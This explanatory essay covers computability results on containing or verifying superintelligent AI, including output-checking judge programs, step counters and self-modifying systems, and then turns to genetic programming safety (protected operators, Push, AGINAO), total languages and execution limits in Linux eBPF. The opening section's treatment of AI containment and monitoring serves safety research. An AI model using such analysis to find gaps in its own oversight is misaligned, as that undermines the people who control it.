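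Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment in a way that excludes one-sided control, which would sometimes block a harmless action to be safe. They argue that restrictions strict enough to allow verification would make a superintelligence useless against problems such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but it does not follow from computability theory. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes containment as unlikely to succeed, notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

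Alfonseca and colleagues also used busy beavers to illustrate how hard prediction is, noting that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. There are now proofs of whether each of those machines halts. The halting problem for arbitrary programs is still undecidable, so undecidability in general is a poor guide to what can be proved about a particular machine.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably because its behaviour is undecidable. This goes beyond what the theorems prove. Python is Turing-complete, but a Python program that prints one word and stops is predictable. Powerful AI systems may well be unpredictable, but showing this requires evidence about those systems.

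In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to the use of Rice's theorem because it concerns the function that a machine computes, while people also care how the machine computes it. Adding idle loops to a machine makes it slower without changing its answers, so any trait that includes a time limit falls outside the theorem. Fox considers intelligence such a trait, since few people would call ChatGPT intelligent if each reply took a year.

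Containment may depend on more than the function a machine computes. A machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then return a harmless answer. It would compute the same function as a safe machine, but anyone able to read its memory could learn the secret. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the halting problem gives the same result without it. A program can simulate another program T on an input I without revealing anything, and then output the secret held in its memory. It leaks the secret only if T finishes, so a checker that could always decide whether a program is contained in Fox's sense would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

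Fox tries to prove that some traits outside Rice's theorem are undecidable. The proof assumes that if for each n there is a procedure that works for machines with n states, then one procedure must work for all n. Busy beavers show why this doesn't follow. For each n there are finitely many two-symbol machines, so a finite table could list which of them stop on a blank tape, but no single procedure can produce all the tables. Fox's conclusion is still true. For example, "contains a no-op and finishes on every input" is outside Rice's theorem but undecidable, because adding a no-op to a program doesn't change what it computes.

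### Building systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no checker can verify every possible AI system. They propose building systems from parts already proven to have a desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Each operation finishes, so the whole network does too.

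If the input also has a fixed size, the question is decidable, because a checker can in principle try every possible input. This is rarely practical, since even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10¹²⁰ versions. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier draft by Melo and colleagues, therefore suggests having a judge program check each output as it appears. If the judge finds a problem, the system returns a safe default answer instead. This works for any model that always finishes, as long as the judge finishes too.

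Putting such a model inside a loop can break the guarantee. An agent calls a language model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Even for programs that always halt, other properties can be undecidable. For example, a program can take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and give a forbidden answer if T has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives the forbidden answer depends on whether T finishes, which no checker can always decide. Exhaustive checking therefore needs a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time. The judge avoids this problem because it examines only outputs that the system produces, but its verdicts are only as reliable as its definition of a bad output. Melo and colleagues take that definition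 as given, and regard writing it as a separate and difficult problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this approach covers only one fixed system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide in general whether a property holds in every possible finite configuration, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. A designer who knows the hardware and limits the changes doesn't need such a broad guarantee, so the strength of the reply depends mostly on which changes the system can make to itself.

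Gumbau Mezquita has a separate theorem for this case. Suppose a fixed procedure turns each version of a program into the next, and let P be a safety property. A program has a second property, Q, if it and its next version either both have P or both lack P. Under certain conditions, including that the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, Q is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem then applies to Q, so no checker can always predict whether a modification will preserve the program's safety status.

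The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's inference that a system's safety can have a lasting guarantee only once the system stops changing what it computes. Let P be the property "returns a number for every input". Suppose each new version first compares the old version's answers to the inputs 0 and 1. If they are equal, the new version returns the old version's answer to the current input plus 1, and if they differ, it runs forever. This procedure meets all the conditions of the theorem. If the first version always returns 0, the next ones always return 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program never stops changing what it computes, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version has P.

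Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a checker can examine only a limited sample of a system's behaviour, so a modified system could always misbehave outside that sample. This is a weakness of testing, but a checker that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs with one argument. Cai and colleagues did this for addition by showing that their network handled every possible column correctly.

A self-modifying system could also adopt only changes that come with a proof, as a Gödel machine would, but it would then miss safe changes whose proofs it couldn't find. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may no longer apply if designers limit a system to a small, fixed set of changes, which would make it less able to improve itself. The designers could then try to prove, once for each kind of change, that it keeps a safe system safe. If they succeeded, a system that started safe would stay safe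 through any sequence of those changes.

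## How can every combination of parts be made to run without crashing?

Designers can rule out many crashes without a checker by defining what every primitive does with every value it may receive. In the list language, HEAD crashes on an empty list. If HEAD of an empty list is defined as 0, SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD returns 0 on [7] instead of crashing.

Genetic programming depends on rules like this because most of its programs are random changes to other random programs. A typical run executes programs about 60 million times, so if one execution in a million crashed the interpreter, the search would break down about 60 times. A program that fails on one example may also be one mutation away from being correct, and a crash would not reveal that.

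### Closure and protected operators

Every primitive has to accept any value that another primitive might pass to it. John Koza, whose 1992 book made genetic programming widely known, called this requirement closure. It has two parts, type consistency and evaluation safety.

Type consistency means that all values are of the same type, usually numbers, so that crossover can put any piece of a program anywhere. This makes "if" awkward, since its first input is normally true or false. A designer can treat negative numbers as false and all others as true, or use an "if" that takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and returns c when a is less than b, and d otherwise.

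Evaluation safety means that no primitive fails while the program runs. The best-known example is protected division, often written %, which returns 1 when the divisor is 0. So 6 % 2 is 3, and 6 % 0 is 1. Designers protect logarithms, square roots and powers in similar ways, and a robot's "move forward" can do nothing when a wall is in front of it. Returning 1 has the small advantage that x % x is 1 for every x, including 0, so evolution can make the number 1 from any input.

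A system can also let programs fail, catch the errors and give the failed programs a bad score. This works if failures are rare. If most programs fail, nearly the whole population gets the same bad score, and selection has little basis for choosing among them.

### One stack for each type

Using only one type seriously restricts programs that need whole numbers, decimals and lists together. Push, the language in which PushGP evolves programs, keeps the types separate and still lets instructions follow one another in any order. Tierra and Avida achieve something similar with machine-like instructions. *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description* (Spector, Perry and colleagues, 2004) sets out Push's rules.

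Push has a separate stack, or pile of values, for each type, including integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point), true-or-false values, names and code. `INTEGER.+` takes the top two integers from the integer stack and puts their sum back. If the stack holds fewer than two integers, the instruction does nothing, which is called a no-op. Division by zero is also a no-op. No instruction can receive a value of the wrong type, because each one takes its inputs only from the stacks for the types it needs.

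The whole grammar fits on one line:

`program ::= instruction | literal | ( program* )`

A program is an instruction, a literal (a fixed value such as 5 or TRUE), or a list of any number of programs in parentheses. The only possible syntax error is unbalanced parentheses.

To run a program, the interpreter puts it on another stack, called EXEC, which holds the items still to be processed. It then repeatedly takes the top item from EXEC until the stack is empty. If the item is an instruction, the interpreter runs it. If it is a literal, the interpreter moves it to the stack for its type. If it is a list, the interpreter puts the contents back on EXEC, with the first item on top.

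Here is how it runs `( 5 1.23 INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.* )`. The top of each stack is on the right.

| Item from EXEC | What happens | Integers | Floats |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole list | its seven items go back on EXEC | empty | empty |
| `5` | moves to the integer stack | 5 | empty |
| `1.23` | moves to the float stack | 5 | 1.23 |
| `INTEGER.+` | finds only one integer, so does nothing | 5 | 1.23 |
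| `( 4 )` | its one item goes back on EXEC | 5 | 1.23 |
| `4` | moves to the integer stack | 5, 4 | 1.23 |
| `INTEGER.-` | subtracts 4 from 5 | 1 | 1.23 |
| `5.67` | moves to the float stack | 1 | 1.23, 5.67 |
| `FLOAT.*` | multiplies 1.23 by 5.67 | 1 | 6.9741 |

The program ends with 1 on the integer stack and 6.9741 on the float stack. `INTEGER.+` did nothing here, but if a mutation inserted a 2 after the 5, `INTEGER.+` would have two integers to add, and the integer result would be 5 + 2 − 4 = 3.

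### Code as data, and the need for limits

A Push program can also work on code. `( DOUBLE EXEC.DEFINE ( INTEGER.DUP INTEGER.+ ) )` creates a new instruction, DOUBLE, which copies the top integer and adds the copy to it. Because the rest of the program is held on the EXEC stack, an instruction can change what runs next. `EXEC.IF` keeps one of the next two items and discards the other, depending on the top true-or-false value. `EXEC.Y` makes a loop by placing `( EXEC.Y A )` beneath the next item, A, so that A runs repeatedly until some instruction removes `( EXEC.Y A )`.

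Conditions, loops and unlimited memory make Push Turing-complete. Two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine's tape: one holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head, and the other holds the symbols to the right. To move the head, the program takes a symbol from one stack and puts it on the other. Push also has instructions that access items deep in a stack, so a program can use a stack as ordinary memory. The no-op rule doesn't limit what Push can compute, because it only changes what happens where another language would report an error.

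Turing-completeness also means Push programs can run forever. `( EXEC.Y ( 1 INTEGER.+ ) )` counts upwards without stopping, and every step is valid. `( EXEC.Y ( CODE.DUP CODE.APPEND ) )` copies code and joins the copy to the original, which doubles its length on every pass. A Push interpreter therefore has to limit both the number of steps and the size of code. A step limit alone would not be enough. Each pass of the doubling program takes about five steps, so 1,000 steps would allow about 200 passes and multiply the length by about 10⁶⁰.

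Spector, Klein and Keijzer (2005), in *The Push3 Execution Stack and the Evolution of Control*, set limits of 150 to 1,000 execution steps and typically capped program size at 100 to 250. An instruction that would have made the code too large did nothing. Programs that ran out of steps received a severe penalty in some runs, a mild one in others, and none in the rest. Without a penalty, a program that would never have stopped could count as a solution.

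The no-op rule makes one question from the previous section trivial, because no valid Push program crashes if the interpreter works correctly. But whether a particular `INTEGER.+` will ever run with too few integers on the stack is still undecidable, by the same kind of reduction as before. Mistakes that would crash a program in another language are just as hard to predict in Push, but they don't stop the program.

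### Programs that rely on no-ops

Some correct programs need the no-op rule. In one run, PushGP evolved this program for factorials (the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120):

`( 1 EXEC.DO*RANGE INTEGER.* )`

The program counts from the input down to 1. It puts each number on the integer stack and then multiplies. With an input of 5, the first multiplication has only the 5 to work with, so it does nothing, whereas a strict language would have stopped there. After that, the stack holds 20, then 60, then 120, and finally 120 again.

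Under the rules in the 2004 language description, the program returns the wrong answer for 0, although Spector and colleagues describe it as correct for every input. It counts up from 0 to 1 and returns 0 × 1 = 0, but the factorial of 0 is 1. The hand-written version in that description begins with an extra step to handle this case.

No-ops also make evolved programs hard to read. One program for reversing a list had 56 instructions. The researchers removed random parts, keeping each shorter version that did equally well, and were left with seven instructions. The program worked on lists of any length, but a reader of the original would have had to work out which of the 56 instructions mattered.

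Programs could solve most of the problems without Push's built-in loop instructions, but most of those that did were convoluted and failed on inputs outside the training examples. They still ran to the end like any other Push program, so nothing in their behaviour would have warned a user.

### AGINAO

AGINAO instead lets programs fail but limits the damage. The project aimed to control a small humanoid robot called NAO with programs that the system wrote for itself. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2018) gives the goal as human-level intelligence on a 2012 desktop computer. The programs, called codelets, typically have 4 to 10 instructions. They run on a virtual machine, a simulated processor whose 65 instructions are much like those of early home computers.

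A change in one pixel of the robot's camera can start a codelet, whose output can start others. The system creates up to a few million of these short runs every second. The virtual machine protects the rest of the system from them in several ways:

- A codelet can't change its inputs, which other codelets may be reading at the same time.
- An illegal operation, such as reading past the end of an input, ends that run and nothing else.
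- Every run has a step budget and a deadline.
- If a codelet keeps failing, AGINAO deletes it.

This protection has gaps. All runs of the same codelet share a small memory, and the machine lets them overwrite one another's values there.

AGINAO also filters codelets before they run. A random generator chooses the instructions, and about 30 rules reject code that is obviously useless, such as a jump to itself or a calculation that uses a register with no value yet. Skaba estimates that these rules cut the number of possible programs of up to seven instructions from more than 10²⁰ to about 10⁸.

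Some faulty programs get through, and Skaba argues in *Heuristic Search in Program Space for the AGINAO Cognitive Architecture* that this can be useful. One example works as a test for "not 25". It compares its input with 25 and, if they differ, outputs 25 and finishes. If they are equal, it jumps back to the comparison, and would repeat this forever because nothing in the loop changes either number. An input of exactly 25 is rare, and the step budget ends the run when it occurs.

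A codelet that survives is scored by how it divides its inputs. It can accept an input, and pass on a result, or reject it. If it accepts a share p of its inputs, its average reward is

r = −p × log₂ p

The reward is zero for a codelet that accepts everything and close to zero for one that accepts almost nothing. It is highest when p is about 0.37. *Evaluating Actuators in a Purely Information-Theory Based Reward Model* (Skaba, 2018) also values movements, by measuring whether the average reward across the system rises after the robot moves. Neither measure compares the robot's behaviour with a correct answer.

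The published evidence is thin. Skaba shows a step-by-step printout of one codelet, which compares 8 with 8 and returns 8, and an excerpt with two codelets from a network of possibly hundreds of thousands. The paper mentions tests on a real robot but gives no scores on any task. It makes a reasonable case that a virtual machine can run huge numbers of random programs safely, but it doesn't show that the robot learned to do anything useful.

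### Wrong answers in place of errors

A made-up value can be indistinguishable from a real one. If HEAD of an empty list is defined as 0, the program SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD, which is meant to find the second largest number in a list, returns 0 for both [5, 0] and [7]. That is correct for [5, 0], but [7] has no second largest number, and the program should have reported that.

Protected division causes a further problem when genetic programming fits formulas to data. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and evolution produces 1 / (x − 2.5). On those inputs, the results all lie between −2 and 2. In gplearn, a Python library for genetic programming, protected division returns 1 whenever the divisor is within 0.001 of zero. Close to 2.5, the formula then behaves like this:

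| x | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.49 | −100 |
| 2.498 | −500 |
| 2.5 | 1 |
| 2.502 | 500 |
| 2.51 | 100 |

The protection prevents an error at 2.5, but the values on either side are enormous, and the training examples don't include them. The cut-off of 0.001 is also arbitrary. In a discussion on gplearn's GitHub page, *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*, a user objects that the cut-off is quite high, and the developer replies, "What's a small number? What's a big number?"

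On 43 formula-fitting problems with very large test sets, Koza's protected division and protected powers made evolved formulas less accurate on new data. Using separate data to choose the final formula did not fix this.

One replacement is the analytic quotient, a / √(1 + b²). The number under the root is always at least 1, so the formula never divides by zero and has no sudden jumps. It did better in the same tests, especially together with the sine function. But it gives different answers from division, such as about 2.68 instead of 3 for 6 and 2, and evolution has to correct for the difference in some other way.

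### Checking formulas with intervals

Formulas without loops are simple enough to check before they run. Interval arithmetic does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For subtraction, the rule is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

If x lies between 1 and 4, then x − 2.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range includes zero, so the system rejects 1 / (x − 2.5), even though the expression works on all four training inputs. With this check, the system can use ordinary division without a special rule for dividing by zero.

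Maarten Keijzer, one of the designers of Push, introduced the method to genetic programming in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (2003). The paper combines it with linear scaling, which calculates the best slope and height for each formula so evolution only has to find the shape of the curve. Together, the two changes improved results on 15 problems.

Interval arithmetic is a one-sided checker, like the ones in the previous section, and rejects some safe formulas. It treats the two x's in x − x as if they could differ, so for x between 1 and 4 it gives a range of −3 to 3, although the answer is always 0. It would therefore reject 1 / (x − x + 1), which is always 1. Affine arithmetic avoids this by tracking which quantities come from the same input. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (2010) describes a system that uses it to discard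 formulas whose results might grow without limit or would be far from the training answers.

In *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, Dick (2017) found that checking formulas only when scoring them did not keep invalid ones out of the population. Dick then built the check into the steps that create new formulas, which produced far fewer invalid formulas and helped the search find good ones more effectively.

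The guarantee covers only the ranges the designer supplies, which usually come from the training data. For x between 1 and 4, 1 / (x − 5) passes the check, but it divides by zero if a new input is 5.

Intervals can also enforce other rules, such as that a result never falls when a certain input rises. In tests on 19 artificial and four real problems, two systems with such rules found formulas that satisfied them, while ordinary genetic programming did not. But the two systems' predictions were less accurate, on the training data and on new data.

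### Grammars and types

Another way to avoid errors is never to build a program whose parts don't fit together. In grammar-guided genetic programming, a designer writes a grammar that says which pieces can go where. For the list language, two rules are enough:

`number ::= HEAD list`

`list ::= input | SORT list | REVERSE list | TAIL list`

In a common version called grammatical evolution, the system evolves a string of numbers, and each number chooses an option from the grammar. The grammar has four options for a list, numbered 0 to 3, so the system divides each number by 4 and uses the remainder. For example, the string 7, 2, 5, 8 gives the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0, which stand for TAIL, REVERSE, SORT and the input. The result is HEAD TAIL REVERSE SORT input, which, read from right to left, is the familiar program for finding the second largest number.

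Any string of numbers follows the grammar, so HEAD can never pass a number to SORT. But a small mutation can change the program a lot. For example, changing the 7 to 8 selects the input straight away, so the program becomes HEAD input and the other three numbers are not used. A string can also run out before the program is complete. Some systems then return to the start of the string. If the string were just 7, they would keep adding TAIL forever, so building the program also needs a limit.

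*Code Building Genetic Programming* (Pantridge and Spector, 2020) describes further drawbacks. Grammar-guided systems need a separate grammar for each type of data, so extending them takes a lot of work, and their results depend heavily on the details of the grammars. Push similarly needs new instructions for new types, and its programs are hard to translate into other languages.

Their system, CBGP, uses stacks like those of Push, but to build a program instead of running it. Each function takes pieces of the types it needs from a stack. If no suitable piece is available, the system discards the function. The no-op therefore happens during construction and does not appear in the finished program, which is ordinary Python.

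Types don't prevent every error. For example, HEAD of an empty list has the right type but still fails. When a CBGP program causes an error, the system catches it and penalizes the program on that training example only, so the program still gets credit for the others.

Pantridge and Spector tested CBGP on seven problems from PSB1. It did significantly better than PushGP on four and significantly worse on two. It did significantly better than a grammar-guided system on five and significantly worse on none. This doesn't show that types are better than no-ops, because the systems had different primitives. For example, CBGP could use Python's function for adding up a list, which makes Vector Average much easier.

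Correct types don't make a program easy to understand either. One CBGP program had to keep the values between a lower and an upper bound. For each value, it checks whether "below the lower bound" is less than "at most the upper bound". This works because Python treats false as 0 and true as 1, so the comparison is true only when the first condition is false and the second is true.

### Ordinary software that ignores its errors

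Human programmers usually want software to stop at an error so that they can find the cause. In 2004 Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT instead made existing programs keep running after errors, an approach they called failure-oblivious computing. The programs were written in C, where a mistake can make a program write past the end of a block of memory and damage other data. Attackers can use such mistakes to take over a computer.

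Rinard's group changed the compiler, the software that turns C into machine code, so that each program checked its own memory accesses. The program skipped any write outside a block of memory, used an invented value for any read outside one, and kept running. A loop searching for a particular character could run forever if it kept receiving zeros, so the group supplied a changing sequence of small numbers that would eventually include the number for that character.

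They tested this on five widely used programs with known memory errors: the mail programs Pine, Mutt and Sendmail, the web server Apache and the file manager Midnight Commander. The known attacks no longer worked, and the programs kept serving their users. Pine had crashed when the sender's name in an email contained too many of certain characters. The new version cut the name short in the list of messages, which had no room for the full name anyway. In Mutt, a similar error now shortened the name of a mail folder. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt already had code to handle that reply.

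Push programs, like these programs, carry on after an error. But evolution tests Push programs with the no-op rule in force, so a successful one may depend on the rule, as the factorial program does. Nobody wrote Pine or Mutt to handle invented values. They still worked because a mail program or web server handles many separate requests, and an error in one rarely affects the next. In a long calculation, each step uses earlier results, so one invented number can make the final answer wrong without anyone noticing.

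## What is lost when every program must finish?

Safe primitives prevent crashes but not endless loops, which is why Push needs a step limit. In a total language, every valid program finishes and returns a value on every input. But some programs become much longer, and the language can't express its own interpreter. Many systems therefore accept any program and stop it when it reaches a step limit, which can leave an action half done.

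### Turner's rules

Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a total language simple enough for first-year students. Its programs are functions defined by equations, and they follow these rules:

- Every primitive returns a value for every input. Turner sets 0 / 0 to 0, and suggests giving HEAD an extra input, the value to return for an empty list. HEAD could also return either an item or a marker for "no item", which the rest of the program then has to handle.
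- Every function covers all possible cases. This rule is explicit in the 2004 version of the proposal, which the blog post *Total functional programming* summarises.
- A function may call itself only on a part of its input.
- A data type can't contain functions that take the same type as input.

This definition of a list's length follows the rules:

`length(empty list) = 0`

`length(first item, then rest) = 1 + length(rest)`

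The list loses an item with every call, so it must eventually be empty. "Repeat REVERSE until the list is in ascending order" is not valid, because a reversed list is not a part of the original. A compiler can check this by reading the program's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out.

The restriction on data types rules out a less obvious way to write a program that never finishes. Suppose a box can contain a function that takes boxes as input, and f is the function that opens a box and applies whatever is inside to the box itself. If someone puts f in a box and gives that box to f, then f applies f to the same box again, and so on forever, even though the definition of f never mentions f.

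The rules also exclude some programs that always finish. Quicksort divides a list into smaller and larger items and then sorts each group. The rules exclude it because the groups, though shorter than the list, are new lists rather than parts of it. Turner replaces quicksort with treesort, which first arranges the items in a tree and makes the same comparisons. Turner estimated, from personal experience rather than a survey of programs, that about 80 percent of everyday algorithms already fit the rules, and conjectured that programmers could rewrite the rest without making them slower.

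If a programmer can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps, they can also give the program a counter that starts at the limit and goes down by one with each call. Turner admits that this method is inelegant.

Total languages can still compute a great deal. System T, which Kurt Gödel published in 1958, has only whole numbers, functions and loops that count down by one. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) explains that System T can express every function on whole numbers that can be proved, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, to always give an answer. One such function is Ackermann's function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A program that counted from zero to this number would finish in theory, but no computer could ever complete it. So even a total language may need a limit on the number of steps in practice.

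### Services that never end

An operating system or a web server is supposed to keep running, which seems to rule out writing one in a total language. Turner's solution is to separate data, which is always finite, from codata, which may go on forever. A service turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of answers. Here is one that keeps a running total:

`serve(total, request, then rest) = total + request, then serve(total + request, rest)`

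If the running total starts at 0 and the requests are 4, 9 and 2, the answers are 4, 13 and 15. The function may call itself with any argument, as long as it first produces an item of the stream. Each answer therefore takes a finite number of steps, though the stream never ends. The language doesn't allow a function that measures the length of an endless stream, because that function would never return.

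In *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, McBride (2007) argues that an operating system should "remain responsive" rather than finish. McBride's example is a café where a customer always has another question and an expert always has an answer. No procedure can recognize every program in a Turing-complete language that eventually answers all its requests, but in Turner's language a program's form guarantees that it will, provided the requests keep coming.

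Some streams are awkward to write. A program that lists the prime numbers has to search for the next one, and the language doesn't allow a search without a limit. The programmer has to supply the limit, for example from the theorem that there is always a prime between n and 2n for any n above 1. If nobody knows a limit, the stream can still output "nothing yet" after each failed attempt, but then its definition no longer guarantees another prime.

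### Why a total language can't express its own interpreter

All the programs in a total language that turn one whole number into another can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An interpreter for them is a function u(i, n) that returns the result of running program i on input n. The interpreter always finishes because all the programs do.

Suppose the language can express u. Then it can also express d(n) = u(n, n) + 1, which runs program n on its own number and adds 1. The table shows this for three made-up programs.

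| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0, which returns its input | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| Program 1, which doubles its input | 0 | **2** | 4 |
| Program 2, which always returns 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| d | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The function d differs from each program n on input n. If the language could express d, then d would be one of the programs and have a number, k. Then d(k) would be u(k, k) + 1. But u(k, k) is by definition d(k), so d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is impossible. The language therefore cannot express u.

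A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because d can run forever on its own number. Computing d(k) requires the interpreter to run d on k, which starts the interpreter again, and so on without ever producing an answer.

Moving to a larger total language helps only partly. *on termination* (McBride, 2003) points out that adding u to a total language gives a larger total language, but one that lacks its own interpreter. Turner therefore imagines a series of languages, each able to run the programs of those below it. This obstacle doesn't apply to writing a compiler for a total language in that language, since a compiler translates programs without running them.

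A learning system has to run its candidate programs to test them, so lacking an interpreter matters more than lacking a compiler would. If the whole system is written in one total language, it can't include an interpreter that runs every program in that language to the end. It can instead build programs in a smaller language or limit how long each one runs.

### The F-omega interpreter

An apparent exception came in 2016, when Brown and Palsberg, in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built an interpreter for F-omega inside F-omega, a typed language in which every program finishes. The argument about d uses n both as a program and as that program's input. In their system, a program's code has a type that depends on the program's own type, and the type checker rejects the step that gives a program its own code.

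The result depends on what counts as an interpreter. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter by Brown and Palsberg's definition. His construction is deliberately trivial. In effect, the "code" can be a pair of a number and the program itself, so the interpreter only has to return the program. Bauer acknowledges that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a much better structure, and concludes that the definition needs to be stricter.

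Ordinary interpreters receive text that may not be a valid program. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) examines this case by giving the interpreter untyped code and making it report type errors itself. The old impossibility result then holds for F-omega too. It therefore applies to a learning system that generates programs as text and passes them to an interpreter. Brown and Palsberg showed that a total language can process its own programs in useful ways if something else has already checked their types.

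### How much longer programs can become

A total language can also make a program longer, and in 1967 Manuel Blum proved that no computable limit on the increase holds in every case. Suppose the limit is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of a function's shortest program in an unrestricted language. Any total language that can work with whole numbers can express some function only with a program longer than that limit, and the same is true for any other computable limit. If n were 10, the total program would need more than 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols, a number with 309 digits.

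The proof uses the same trick as the argument about interpreters. It builds an unrestricted program P that can read its own text and so knows its own length, m. P works like this:

1. It lists every program in the total language with at most 2 to the power 2ᵐ symbols, and numbers them from 0.
2. If its input i is a number on the list, it runs program i on i and returns the result plus 1.
3. If i is not on the list, it returns 0.

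P always finishes, because the programs it runs are total. For each program on the list, P gives a different answer on at least one input, so none of them computes the same function as P. The total language can still express this function by storing the answers in a table, but any program that does so is too long to be on the list.

Harper (2014) explains informally in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* that a program in a total language has to include the reason why it finishes. In an unrestricted language, a programmer can prove separately that the program finishes, or not prove it at all.

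The function in the proof is artificial, and Harper accepts that the theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists. To show that ordinary problems can be awkward too, Harper uses the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly:

`gcd(m, 0) = m`

`gcd(0, m) = m`

`gcd(m, n) = gcd(m − n, n)` if m is greater than n

`gcd(m, n) = gcd(m, n − m)` if m is less than n

System T can't express this directly, because its loops count down by one, while these calls subtract larger amounts. A program can use a counter that starts at m + n, but Harper objects that such counters make programs more complicated and slower. Turner also found this function difficult to write naturally.

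Harper's equations omit the case in which m and n are equal and positive, a mistake that Turner's rules would have caught. For example, gcd(12, 8) leads to gcd(4, 8) and then gcd(4, 4), which no equation covers. Every pair of positive numbers ends this way. The equations need another line, gcd(m, m) = m, and a compiler that checks for complete cases would have reported the missing case.

Newer total languages handle such functions better than System T. In Lean, for example, a programmer can write the usual equations and add a proof that m + n falls with every call. The proof doesn't run with the program, so it doesn't slow the program down. Harper describes a similar separation of proof and program in NuPRL, an older system. Blum's theorem still applies if the proof counts towards the program's length, but for many everyday functions the proof is short.

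The Collatz loop is harder, because nobody has proved that it always finishes. A total language therefore can't express the obvious program for the Collatz Numbers problem in PSB1. Limiting the inputs solves this: the longest sequence for starting numbers up to 10,000 takes 261 steps, so a counter that starts at 261 is enough.

Even a modest increase in program length can make a search for programs take much longer. In a language with 20 primitives, five extra steps multiply the number of possible chains by 3.2 million. A total language keeps the search from spending time on programs that never finish, but a step budget can limit that waste without making programs longer.

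### Running any program on a budget

A total language can express an interpreter for any programming language, including itself, if the interpreter also takes a step budget b. The interpreter runs a program for at most b steps and returns either the result or "out of steps". It always finishes because the budget goes down with every step.

The earlier contradiction then disappears. Suppose a program runs the interpreter on the program's own code with a budget of b steps, and adds 1 to any result. Any result the interpreter returned would be wrong, because the program's output would be 1 higher. The interpreter must therefore run out of steps, which means the program takes more than b steps on its own code.

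*A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) describes a similar tool built in System T. It takes a System T program and an amount of "fuel", and simplifies the program until it reaches the final result. The tool is large, at 336 kibibytes even when condensed, because System T has no convenient way to represent structured data. Brown also showed that no System T program can calculate from a program's code how much fuel will be enough. If one could, adding it to the tool would produce the unlimited version that Bauer had proved impossible. The amount of fuel therefore has to come from outside, or the user has to keep trying larger amounts, as Levin search does.

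McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, separates the description of a program from the decision to keep running it. A function in this construction doesn't call itself. It returns either an answer or a request, which consists of the input for the next call and instructions for continuing once the result arrives. The Collatz loop becomes:

`collatz(1) = answer 1`

`collatz(n) = request collatz(n / 2)` if n is even

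`collatz(n) = request collatz(3n + 1)` if n is odd and greater than 1

Each of these steps finishes, so a total language accepts the definition, whether or not the whole sequence always ends. A separate program, the driver, decides what to do with the requests. McBride describes several drivers:

- One has a supply of "petrol" and uses a unit for each call. Starting from 5, the Collatz loop reaches 1 after five calls, so it needs five units. With four, the driver returns "no answer". Adding petrol can turn "no answer" into an answer, but never the reverse.
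- Another pauses after each request, so the user can continue or interrupt.
- A third requires a proof that the chain of requests ends for every input. With that proof, the definition becomes an ordinary total function.

The same method can describe any Turing machine, with a request for each step. McBride concludes that total and unrestricted languages can do the same things, and that "the difference is in what you can promise". This is persuasive if the driver counts as part of the system. The language itself still can't express the unlimited interpreter u, so the driver has to keep raising the step limit or agreeing to continue from outside the language. This separation is useful for safety, because a learning system can write the definitions while people control the driver.

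### Limits in Linux and Ethereum

Linux and Ethereum both run programs from untrusted users. Linux checks a program before running it, while Ethereum charges for each operation as the program runs.

In Linux, eBPF programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and do jobs such as filtering network traffic. An endless loop there could freeze the whole computer. Linux therefore uses a verifier, which follows the paths a program could take and rejects the program if the check isn't finished after a million instructions, a limit set in 2019. A loop that runs 50 instructions 1,000 times may use up 50,000 of the million. Many systems don't let users without special privileges load programs at all, and those that do limit these users to programs of 4,096 instructions.

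For longer loops, Linux has provided a function called `bpf_loop` since 2022. It repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times, and the verifier doesn't have to follow every pass. The program still has to finish, but if one such loop runs inside another, the inner code can run about 70 trillion times, which would take almost 20 hours at a billion passes a second.

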